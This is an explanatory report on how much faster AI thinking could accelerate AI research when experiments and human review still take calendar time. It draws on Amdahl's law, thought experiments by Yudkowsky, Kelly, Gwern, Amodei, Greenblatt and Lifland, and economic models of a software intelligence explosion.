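# How far faster AI thinking speeds up capability gains when ideas must still be tested

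## How thinking, testing and human checking share the time of research

AI systems now do a growing part of the work of improving AI. They write code, propose experiments and interpret results, often much faster than a person could. But reasoning alone rarely settles whether a new idea is any good, so someone has to test it, for example by training a model with it. How fast AI capabilities improve therefore depends on how long it takes to come up with ideas, test them and have people check the results. The same is true of progress in medicine, materials and other technical fields that AI research may speed up.

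The debate began in 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Self-improving machines were speculative for decades, but *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a narrower version of Good's idea, a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of hardware. This would still have to wait for tests, though not for new chip factories. Forethought discusses two such obstacles: a fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation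 of AI could take months. Forethought thinks developers could plausibly work around both.

### One research cycle

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that reordering the training data would let a model learn more from the same computing power. She works out what the change should do and writes the code. She trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and waits. When the runs finish, she reads the results and decides whether to drop the idea, alter it or try it on a larger model. A colleague reads her code before it goes into the company's shared codebase.

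A research cycle is one round of having an idea, preparing a test, running it, reading the result and deciding what to do next. When a researcher tests an idea with two training runs and a colleague checks her code, her thinking time includes having the idea, writing the code and reading the results. Testing time is the wait for the two runs, and checking time is the time her colleague spends on the code.

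Some terms for checking need to stay apart:

- Verification means finding out by a test, a proof or an experiment whether an idea works.
- Human review means a person checking a particular piece of AI output before anyone accepts it.
- Oversight is broader, and means people's ability to notice, judge and stop what AI systems and their developers are doing.

A code change can pass verification because it makes the model learn more, but still fail review because nobody can follow how the code works. A company can also review every line it ships without anyone outside knowing what it is building.

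AI speeds up some parts of the thinking more than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the Claude developer's account of its own work, divides research into deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. The company reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. Any estimate of how much of a research cycle AI speeds up should exclude the hours a person still spends deciding what is worth doing.

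### Thinking speed and tokens per second

Thinking speed is how much reasoning a system completes per unit of calendar time, compared with a person doing the same work. Published figures seldom measure it directly and usually give output speed in tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, generates 45 to 49 tokens per second, according to the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (*GPT-6 Astra*). The company equates a million tokens with about 1,500 printed pages, so the model produces roughly four pages a minute. Other leading models run at similar rates. The education company DeepLearning.AI gives 52.8 tokens per second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Debuts Another Opus*) and 78.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro (*DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*).

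Hardware can change these numbers a great deal. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), Kimi K2.6 reached 981 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, 23 times the median speed among providers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service on Cerebras hardware that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed.

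Tokens per second is a poor guide to the speed of research because models differ in how many tokens they need. GPT-6 Astra has five effort levels, and its output speed hardly changes between them, but its time per task does. Artificial Analysis measured 3.1 minutes per task and a score of 43 on its intelligence index at the lowest level, and 19.2 minutes and a score of 57 at the highest, which used more than five times as many tokens. The fastest models are also not the most capable. In one edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 had the highest output speeds, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest intelligence scores.

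Long research sessions add another delay, because a model has to process the text it has been working from before it can write anything, and this takes longer as the text grows. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* found that each extra stretch of text added a longer wait than the one before for the GPT-5.6 models, but nearly the same wait each time for the Claude models.

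Minutes per task is a better measure, but Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* calculates it by dividing the number of output tokens by the output speed. This leaves out the time the model spends waiting for a program or an experiment to run, which can be most of the time in research.

One example from Anthropic includes the time spent on tests. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave the problem to Claude. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the cause, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic says such work would normally take two to three days, which makes Claude roughly 8 to 12 times faster, assuming eight-hour working days. This is a single case that Anthropic chose, and each test in it was quick.

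### Faster thinking, more copies and better thinking

Faster chips let a model finish the same chain of reasoning sooner. Running a thousand copies of the model lets a thousand chains proceed at once, but each takes as long as before. A better model may work at the same pace and make fewer mistakes. It may also have better research taste, which is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

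Running more copies of an AI helps with parallel work, where the steps can run at the same time, such as searching a thousand files for a bug. It helps much less with serial work, where each step has to wait for the one before, as in a long proof. Forethought expects that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. But a company's automated researchers would have to share its experimental compute, the computing power it uses to test ideas.

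A better model can take more or less time to finish a task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5, at its highest effort, averaged 36.2 minutes on a set of office-style tasks, against 24.1 minutes for the older Opus 4.8, mainly because it took 103 turns per task rather than 55. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the opposite on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, where Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These figures are the company's own and rest on simulated response times, but they show how a better model can finish sooner by needing fewer steps.

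### How long a test takes

Tests differ in length far more than models differ in speed. The durations below are rough, and individual cases fall outside them.

| Test | What it can establish | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Whether one piece of code gives the expected output | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Proof checker | Whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules | Seconds to minutes |
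| Small training run | Whether an idea helps a small AI model | Minutes to a day |
| Simulation | How a design behaves in a computer model of the world | Seconds to weeks |
| Laboratory assay | Whether a substance has a particular effect in a sample | Hours to weeks |
| Large training run | Whether an idea helps at the size of a leading AI model | Weeks to months |
| Clinical trial | Whether a treatment is safe and effective in people | Months to years |

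A three-year clinical trial lasts about a hundred million times as long as a one-second unit test. An AI system that writes software can therefore test many ideas in an afternoon, while one that designs medicines may wait years to learn whether its best idea worked.

More equipment shortens some of these waits. A company with enough chips can run a hundred small training runs side by side. But within a single run, each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the previous one, so much of the run must happen in sequence. Some physical effects cannot be hurried at all. As Anthropic observes, no one, however intelligent, can learn what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed.

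*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* explores the uses of accelerated thought by imagining a sealed room, borrowed from a Japanese cartoon, in which a year passes for every day outside. Programmers could enter it and come out the next day with a year's worth of improvements to a phone's operating system. The company would still have to test the new features in real conditions, review them and deliver them to customers at the ordinary pace. Clinical research would gain even less, since the patients are outside the room. The essay notes that the comparison with AI is imperfect, because a mind running on a computer can exchange messages with the outside world while it works and turn to another task while it waits.

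### Amdahl's law

The rule behind the example of the sealed room comes from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a machine speeds up only those parts of a program that can use them. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. Let the original process take one unit of time, let p be the share of that time that gets faster, and let s be the factor by which it does. The unchanged part still takes 1 − p and the faster part now takes p/s. The speed-up of the whole is the old time divided by the new:

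S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes up 70% of the research cycle and becomes 30 times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor, S, of 3.1. If thinking takes up 95%, S is 12.2. However fast thinking becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is thinking's original share of the cycle. This limit is 3.3 at 70% and 20 at 95%. Making thinking 300 times faster instead of 30 therefore raises S only from 3.1 to 3.3 at 70%, but from 12.2 to 18.8 at 95%. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI research could become is about the value of p.

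In an invented example, a research cycle takes ten days, with six days of thinking, three of testing and one of human checking. The factor of 30 is also invented.

| | Thinking (days) | Testing (days) | Human checking (days) | Whole cycle (days) | Speed-up | Checking as share of cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Thinking 30 times faster | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 24% |
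| Test time halved as well | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 37% |

Thinking 30 times faster makes the research cycle only 2.4 times faster. The 14-fold speedup that OpenAI advertises for its fastest service would make the cycle 2.3 times faster, and the 365-fold speedup of the sealed room would make it 2.5 times faster.

Shortening tests saves a larger share of the research cycle once thinking is fast. Halving the test time saves a day and a half in either case, but that is 15% of the original cycle and 36% of the one with accelerated thinking. OpenAI describes a broadly similar change among its own researchers, who commonly start a batch of experiments overnight and look at the results in the morning. The company says its faster service is letting them fit several rounds into a working day, but it gives no timings. Faster output does not shorten a training run, so the benefit depends on experiments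 that finish within hours.

Human checking takes one day per cycle throughout this example, so faster cycles mean more checking each year. A group working through one cycle after another would finish about 37 in a year at the start, 87 with faster thinking, and 135 with shorter tests as well. Its reviewers' workload would therefore rise from about 37 days a year to 135. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a new bottleneck there as more code moved through the company.

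### What Amdahl's law leaves out

The formula usually assumes that the tasks in a job stay the same and only their speed changes. A reader of the newsletter Import AI objected in a comment that these tasks keep changing in response to AI.

If thinking is plentiful, researchers might reason for longer before each test, learn more from each result, and so need fewer tests. Suppose a project took ten of the ten-day cycles, and better choices of experiment cut that to five. With thinking 30 times faster, the project would fall from 100 days to 21, a speed-up of 4.8. That is almost twice the limit of 2.5 that the formula gives for faster thinking alone. The formula cannot be used to determine how far thinking can replace tests, which is disputed.

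Testing can also come to take up a larger share of research time. Anthropic's staff, with the help of its models, have produced far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. When the number of ideas grows faster than the compute available for experiments, each idea may wait longer to be tested.

In the ten-day example, thinking, testing and checking also happen one after another, but a research group can think about one project while it tests another. The stage with the least capacity then limits how many projects the group completes. If every project needs a day of checking and only one person can do it, the group finishes at most one project a day, however many it has under way.

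All of these calculations concern a single rise in speed. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim, that AI progress keeps speeding up without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. In the ten-day cycle, this would require faster tests as well as faster thinking, because thinking already takes only 0.2 of the remaining 4.2 days.

Forethought argues that experiments and training runs could become progressively quicker, because better algorithms have steadily reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. It estimates that for language models this requirement has halved about every six months. AI companies have put such savings partly into cheaper models and partly into more capable ones, and a company that uses the whole saving to train a larger model waits as long as before. If it used the whole saving to shorten tests, two halvings would cut the three days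 of testing to 18 hours. The whole cycle would then last just under two days, and human checking would take up half of it.

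## Arguments and thought experiments on whether thinking can replace testing

In the ten-day research cycle, faster thinking did not shorten the three days of testing. Better reasoning could shorten them by making some tests unnecessary. Writers on AI have argued since at least 2008 about how much testing reasoning could replace. They have relied mostly on thought experiments because nobody has had a fast enough mind to test the question directly.

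### How much a mind can learn from little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that thinking can replace testing in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and each change carries one bit of information. The changes stop after a month and a half, and the roughly four million bits form a picture of objects in another universe. A second picture arrives ten years later, and then a third. By the fifth, physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see. Humanity eventually outwits the slow-thinking aliens who sent the pictures, taking half a billion years, or three of the aliens' days.

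Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. In theory, each bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so twenty ideal bits could single out one theory among a million. A short video contains far more than twenty bits. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

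In the most thorough reply, titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, argues that most of those bits are worthless for the purpose. Once twenty frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, the next two thousand add almost nothing. Two falling apples attract each other so weakly that they seem to fall in parallel, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. By titotal's estimate, the force between two apples half a metre apart is about two trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple roughly ten billion times harder. The physicist Henry Cavendish had to build a delicate balance with a 160-kilogram ball, and shield it from draughts, to measure such a force. To support the argument, titotal illustrated the post with computer graphics of an apple and some grass, made without any law of gravity in the code.

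Yudkowsky claimed only that the machine would be considering general relativity, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory, whereas titotal takes him to mean that the machine would think general relativity fairly likely. Yudkowsky's weaker claim may well be true, but it does less to show that thinking can replace testing, because a researcher who has thought of the right theory still has to tell it apart from the wrong ones. Even in the story, the humans rule out one of their two leading theories after the second picture and have to make a major revision to the other after the third. They need much less data than the aliens would, but they still have to read the aliens' physics papers and use the aliens' laboratories before they can build anything.

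*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes a practical test of whether a machine can reach insights like the theory of relativity. A machine that did so using only what Einstein knew would be better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than his thought experiment about a falling apple.

### Ways to need fewer or faster tests

Yudkowsky returned to the question with Nate Soares in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that waiting for tests would slow down even a very fast civilisation, as Amdahl's law implies. But they also expect thinking to reduce the time that testing takes, and they list six ways it could do so.

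Existing observations may already be enough to answer a question. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of general relativity, which explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured. In their view, careful thinkers could therefore accept the theory before the solar eclipse of 1919 confirmed a new prediction. They regard the rule that only new observations count as a crutch for scientists prone to hindsight bias and cheating. However, titotal notes that the Mercury measurements came from centuries of precise telescope work. Thinking could replace the next test because earlier astronomers had already observed so much.

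A reasoner may find a faster test that is just as reliable. For example, a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested general relativity in less than a day using clocks on satellites, without waiting for an eclipse. The gain depends on what equipment already exists.

Many quick, unreliable tests can also replace one slow, reliable test. Suppose each quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time. If nine of them run at once and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if small training runs all give the same wrong answer about large ones, running more of them won't correct the error.

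An AI company could also test ten changes at once by trying them in different combinations across one batch of training runs, then working out which of them helped. This suits a fast-thinking AI, because it takes more analysis but less waiting for results. It works less well when the changes affect one another, since the company then needs more runs to separate their effects.

The most speculative suggestion is to build devices that do the experiments faster. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, an AI might order a single bacterium whose genes produce all of them, or a bacterium that takes instructions by radio. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as things to look for. Anyone developing such organisms would have to test them too.

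Lastly, a designer can skip the test and build something that works whichever guess is correct. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, engineers programmed GPS satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. This is a good strategy when a few guesses cover the possibilities and one design can serve them all, but a drug that works under ten theories of a disease is harder to imagine.

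People already substitute thinking for testing when tests are expensive. Software engineers try things constantly and fix what breaks, while the designers of space probes spend years getting the craft right and give it instruments for experiments nobody has thought of yet. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which was planned to take 15 years and finished two years early, after researchers used better methods and equipment to map most of the genome in the final two years. The researchers got around the bottleneck, but they shortened the schedule by only about an eighth.

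These examples make it unlikely that testing time would stay the same while thinking became thousands of times faster. The size of the speed-up depends on how often each method would work, which is not clear from the examples. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce nearly every item on the list with "sometimes".

### What a sped-up AI can do while it waits

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, defends fast thinking in a different way. Gwern considers a sealed room where a year passes for each day outside, and finds surprisingly few uses for it. A researcher inside cannot order a missing chemical, replace a broken hard drive or ask a colleague whether an idea is foolish. She also ages a year for every year she works. Gwern suspects that people who doubt the value of fast AI imagine it has the same limits.

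In Gwern's essay, an emulated human brain running 365 times faster than a person escapes most of these problems because it can send messages, switch tasks, use the world's power plants and laboratories, and gain abilities that a human brain lacks. It does not age, so it could spend decades of its own time mastering a dozen subjects. Waiting would still be tedious, since a web page that loads in one second would seem to take more than six minutes, but the brain could slow itself down while it waited.

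Working on other problems while a test runs lets an AI complete more projects in a year, but each project still takes as long as its own chain of experiments. If a cancer drug needs five studies, each dependent on the one before, an AI that works on malaria while it waits for results won't finish the cancer drug any sooner. Gwern's reply is therefore stronger for fields with many separate problems than for those where everything depends on one long sequence of experiments.

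### Knowledge that has to come from the world

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in his 2008 blog essay *Thinkism* against the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem, which he calls "thinkism." He says nobody could work out how cells age just by thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Getting those data takes experiments on living things, and a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Similarly, he argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepts that simulated cells will one day run much faster than real ones, but someone would still have to check the simulations against real cells, which takes calendar time.

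*A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case against simulating the body from first principles. Biology has no equivalent of the physical laws that let researchers simulate how planets form, and its processes take anywhere from femtoseconds to decades.

Kelly expects AI to accelerate discovery, he hopes significantly, and denies only that discovery could become instant. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to his essay, therefore concentrates on how much faster it could get. It suggests running experiments faster, more efficiently and in parallel, and choosing better ones, a list that largely overlaps with that of Yudkowsky and Soares. A higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand.

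The reply also gives historical cases in which, it argues, progress was delayed until someone had the idea. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before they built microscopes that could reveal cells. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen made the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze device of about 30 gears that displayed the positions of the planets, and nothing as complex appeared for another 1,400 years.

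These cases are good evidence that some discoveries were available to anyone who thought of them. They are weak evidence of what proportion of discoveries were like that, because the list includes only ideas that worked. An ancient engineer with a hundred equally plausible ideas would have needed to build many of them to find out that the balloon was the one that worked. *Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, when it roughly estimates that innovation was three or four times faster than before. But governments also spent heavily on research and hired many more scientists, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of better thinking.

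Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extend Kelly's concern from laboratories to the rest of society in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy because each stage of the process has its own speed limit. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan names the stages as invention, innovation and diffusion. The limits he lists include researchers' tendency to crowd around the same ideas, the gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably, the time people take to learn new tools, and the slow change of organisations, laws and norms. According to a review of their work, published on the legal site Jotwell, buying more chips does not speed up innovation or diffusion. For example, a company has to wait until hospitals use its product to learn how it fails there.

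*AI is not normal technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that AI must therefore resemble earlier technologies, since a process can start slowly and speed up later. These speed limits are also hard to apply to AI research itself, because a company that tests a new training method on its own chips need not wait for customers to change their habits or for a legislature to act. Of the limits on Narayanan's list, herding and reliability seem the most likely to affect such research. The others matter more for medicines, machines and other things that people outside the company must adopt.

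### Limits that may loosen over time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world in days and the idea that they would add very little.

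Amodei borrows the economists' notion of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of something. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. In the same way, he asks how much more intelligence helps with a given task, and what else the task needs. He lists five things that can hold it back:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells grow and chemicals react in their own time, and many experiments have to follow one another.
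- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how densely a chip can pack its transistors.

Amodei's main addition is that most of these limits may weaken over time. An AI might at first have to wait for animal experiments, then develop a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. It might also help build the bigger accelerator. He expects other factors to leave intelligence "heavily bottlenecked" at first, and AI to find more and more ways around all of them except physical laws. This could reconcile Kelly with Yudkowsky, since Kelly would be describing the early years and Yudkowsky the later ones.

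In biology, Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. He believes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which he takes as a sign that they depend more on skill than on luck or long experiments. He also notes that scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. This is a better example than the balloon, because laboratories capable of the work existed for much of that time. However, scientists spent some of those 25 years on experiments to find out what the bacterial system did.

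People disagree about whether greater intelligence keeps bringing benefits. The newsletter Noahpinion quotes a conjecture that intelligence has an upper bound, so that improving it is like making a ball rounder: after a while there is little left to improve. Under the conjecture, machines would still have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory. If it is right, better thinking would replace fewer tests than Amodei expects, but faster thinking would still help where thinking takes most of the time. Amodei says the key question is how fast the limits can be overcome and in what order. His framework does not answer that question, and his tenfold figure is an informed guess from a former biologist whose company sells AI.

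### The slow-corporation comparison

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland try to get a numerical estimate from a thought experiment that compares three imaginary AI companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
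| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The differences in time stand for differences in thinking speed. If AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, they can fit 50 years of thought into a calendar year, but their chips seem to them to run 50 times slower. That is why AutomatedCorp has more time but fewer chips, and why the total compute is the same for all three. The factor of 50 comes partly from working hours, since AI systems that never stop work about three times as many hours as people do.

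Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match all of SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they argue it should bring a similar gain, at least roughly tenfold. Their best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be crippled but that AutomatedCorp would be only a little faster than NormalCorp has to explain why today's human speed is special.

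Amdahl's law offers one explanation, since it implies that slowing researchers' thinking can hurt much more than speeding it up by the same factor helps. Take the ten-day cycle, with six days of thinking and four of testing and checking. If the researchers thought 50 times slower, the cycle would take 304 days, about 30 times as long. If they thought 50 times faster, it would take 4.1 days, a speed-up of only 2.4 times.

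Greenblatt and Lifland answer such arguments by imagining aliens who think 50 times slower than people. The aliens could wrongly conclude that a company staffed at human speed would gain little. People should not make the same mistake, they argue, unless they have evidence that returns start to diminish at exactly human speed. The ten-day example does provide such evidence, because the human researchers spend 60% of each cycle thinking, whereas the aliens would spend 99% and could see that thinking was holding them up. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that understanding how research works today can settle the matter without experiments that vary the staff. This doubt has some merit, because researchers with far more time to think might choose different tests.

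Another objection is that AI companies have adapted to their present mix of staff and chips. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to a wheat farm with about the right amount of water for its land. Losing 99% of the water would ruin the harvest, but having 100 times as much would hardly improve it. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp, so part of its failure would come from the sudden switch to a mix its methods weren't designed for. A company that had always had slow staff and abundant chips would have developed suitable methods and might do much better.

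The two authors reply that the AI industry has never stayed close to one balance. The compute used in research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the current wave of AI in 2012, and research kept advancing. Companies also can't pay for staff who think much faster, so there is no reason to suppose they have reached the ideal amount of thinking. This is a good argument against a narrow optimum. But the growth took more than a decade, which gave people time to adjust, while an AI workforce could arrive much faster. The largest training runs also grew, so companies may not be able to run many more tests near full size than before.

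The comparison also leaves out much of the time spent waiting for training runs to finish. Taken literally, the thought experiment would let AutomatedCorp train a model for five years, while SlowCorp could not finish a run that takes a month. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore both effects and consider only total compute. This makes the companies easier to compare, but in real research, faster thinking does not shorten a three-month training run. Their 20-fold guess is therefore more informative about sharing a limited supply of compute than about long tests that must run one after another.

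### Why 50 times more researchers are not 50 times faster

AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many researchers as NormalCorp as well as faster ones. Extra researchers help less than extra speed because they duplicate one another's work, need coordination and sometimes have to wait for each other's results. Economists often describe this parallelisation penalty with an exponent:

Equivalent gain in speed = (increase in number of researchers)^λ

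When λ is 1, doubling the staff is as good as doubling everyone's speed, and when it is 0, extra staff add nothing. With λ at 0.4, a harsh penalty for adding staff, having 50 times as many researchers is equivalent to making everyone about 5 times faster (50^0.4).

| Increase in researchers | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 50 times | 3.2 | 4.8 | 15.5 |
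| 1,000 times | 7.9 | 15.8 | 126 |

Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this penalty by giving SlowCorp only five times fewer staff than NormalCorp. They treat an increase from 800 to 4,000 people as equivalent to one from 4,000 to 200,000, which implies a λ of 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Each increase is then worth as much as making the staff a little over three times faster. Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage in thinking therefore comes from its 50-fold speed rather than its larger staff. If AI systems were numerous but no faster than people, the case for a 20-fold gain would be much weaker.

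A 20-fold gain in research would speed up overall AI progress by less than 20 times, because progress also depends on larger training runs. Greenblatt and Lifland think such a gain would probably produce at least three years' worth of progress in one year.

Thought experiments can show that a fast mind might need fewer tests. They can also expose inconsistent beliefs, such as assuming, without giving a reason, that slow staff would be ruinous but fast staff would be useless. They cannot establish how large the effect is. The arguments here are compatible with either Greenblatt and Lifland's 20-fold gain, which rests on their guess about SlowCorp, or the 2.4-fold gain in the ten-day cycle, which rests on an invented division of the researchers' time.

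## Economic models of research that needs both thought and experiments

Any estimate of the speed-up depends on an assumption about how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists typically express such an assumption with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs, such as workers and machines. One common kind includes a number for how easily one input can replace another.

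### A formula with a ceiling

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), uses such a function to work out how much faster AI software would improve if thinking became plentiful while computing power stayed the same:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is the pace of progress, L is the amount of thinking and K is experimental compute. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much experiments matter at the start, and r reflects how easily thinking can replace them. L, K and Y are set to 1 at today's levels, so Y = 5 means progress five times as fast as now.

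Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows. If r is below 0, L^r shrinks as L grows. At r = −1, for example, a thousand times as much thinking makes L^r a thousandth as large. In the limit, only a remains inside the brackets, and Y approaches a^(1/r). Progress cannot go faster than this, however much thinking is added. With a at 0.5 and r at −1, the ceiling is 0.5^(−1), or 2.

At r = −1 the formula matches Amdahl's law, with a as the share of the research cycle that faster thinking leaves unchanged. That share was 0.4 in the ten-day cycle, which gives the limit of 2.5. An r closer to 0 describes research in which people can rearrange the work to use more thinking and fewer experiments. At r = 0 the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function, and there is no limit. Economists often convert r into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which is higher when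 one input can more easily replace the other.

The table shows the pace of progress, relative to today's, with a at 0.5 and experimental compute fixed.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times as much thinking | 900 times as much thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17 | 1,024 |
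| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 30 | None |

The 900-fold increase comes from a scenario in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. A company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. At r = −0.4, L^r falls from 1 to 0.066. The average of 0.066 and the unchanged 1 for compute is 0.533, and raising that to the power of 1/r, or −2.5, gives 4.8, so progress is 4.8 times as fast. At r = 0, the same workforce makes progress 30 times as fast.

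With only ten times as much thinking, the result is 2.4 for r = −0.4 and 3.2 for r = 0, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data. A company could therefore see good returns from its first AI researchers and still be close to a ceiling.

Counting 30 copies as 30 times as much thinking is also generous. Under the harsh penalty used earlier for adding staff (λ = 0.4), running 30 copies has the same effect as a speedup of about 3.9 times, so total thinking increases 117-fold instead of 900-fold. Progress would then be 4 times faster at r = −0.4, 6 times at r = −0.2 and 11 times at r = 0.

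The weight a has a large effect on the ceiling, though Davidson treats it as less important than r and keeps it at 0.5. At r = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 when a is 0.5, about 410 when a is 0.3, and 6 when a is 0.7, so people who agree about r can still disagree about whether AI research could speed up tenfold.

### Epoch's argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI used this kind of function to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon stall for lack of experiments. In the passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch says it knows of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it looks at other parts of the economy. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were similar, Epoch argued, the acceleration would end before software became even ten times more efficient.

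An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to an r of about −0.4, so Davidson reconstructs the argument with a ceiling of about six. With a fixed supply of chips, progress would then slow and fall further below the ceiling, because once researchers have made the easy improvements, each new one takes more experiments than the last. Davidson has been told that economists' estimates of r range from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling anywhere from 2 to 100.

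Epoch's comparison is a reasonable starting point when no direct evidence exists, but factories and AI companies use capital differently. Davidson observes that a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of trying an idea on a smaller model first. Later attempts to measure the elasticity in AI companies have been inconclusive.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson gives seven reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks in AI research, beginning with the ones he considers least important. He notes that economists find r hard to measure because many things besides the mix of inputs affect output. This is a good reason to trust the manufacturing figure less, but it doesn't suggest that the true value is closer to 0, since the errors could go in either direction.

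Studies of longer periods tend to find values closer to 0. Davidson borrows the economist Chad Jones's explanation that a firm with a sudden surplus of workers cannot use them well at first, but in time invents ways to do so. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks, while a human industry would need years. But the reorganisation might also have to wait for tests, because the company would have to find out whether its new methods worked. For example, before replacing large experiments with small ones, it would need to run some large ones to check that the small ones were not misleading.

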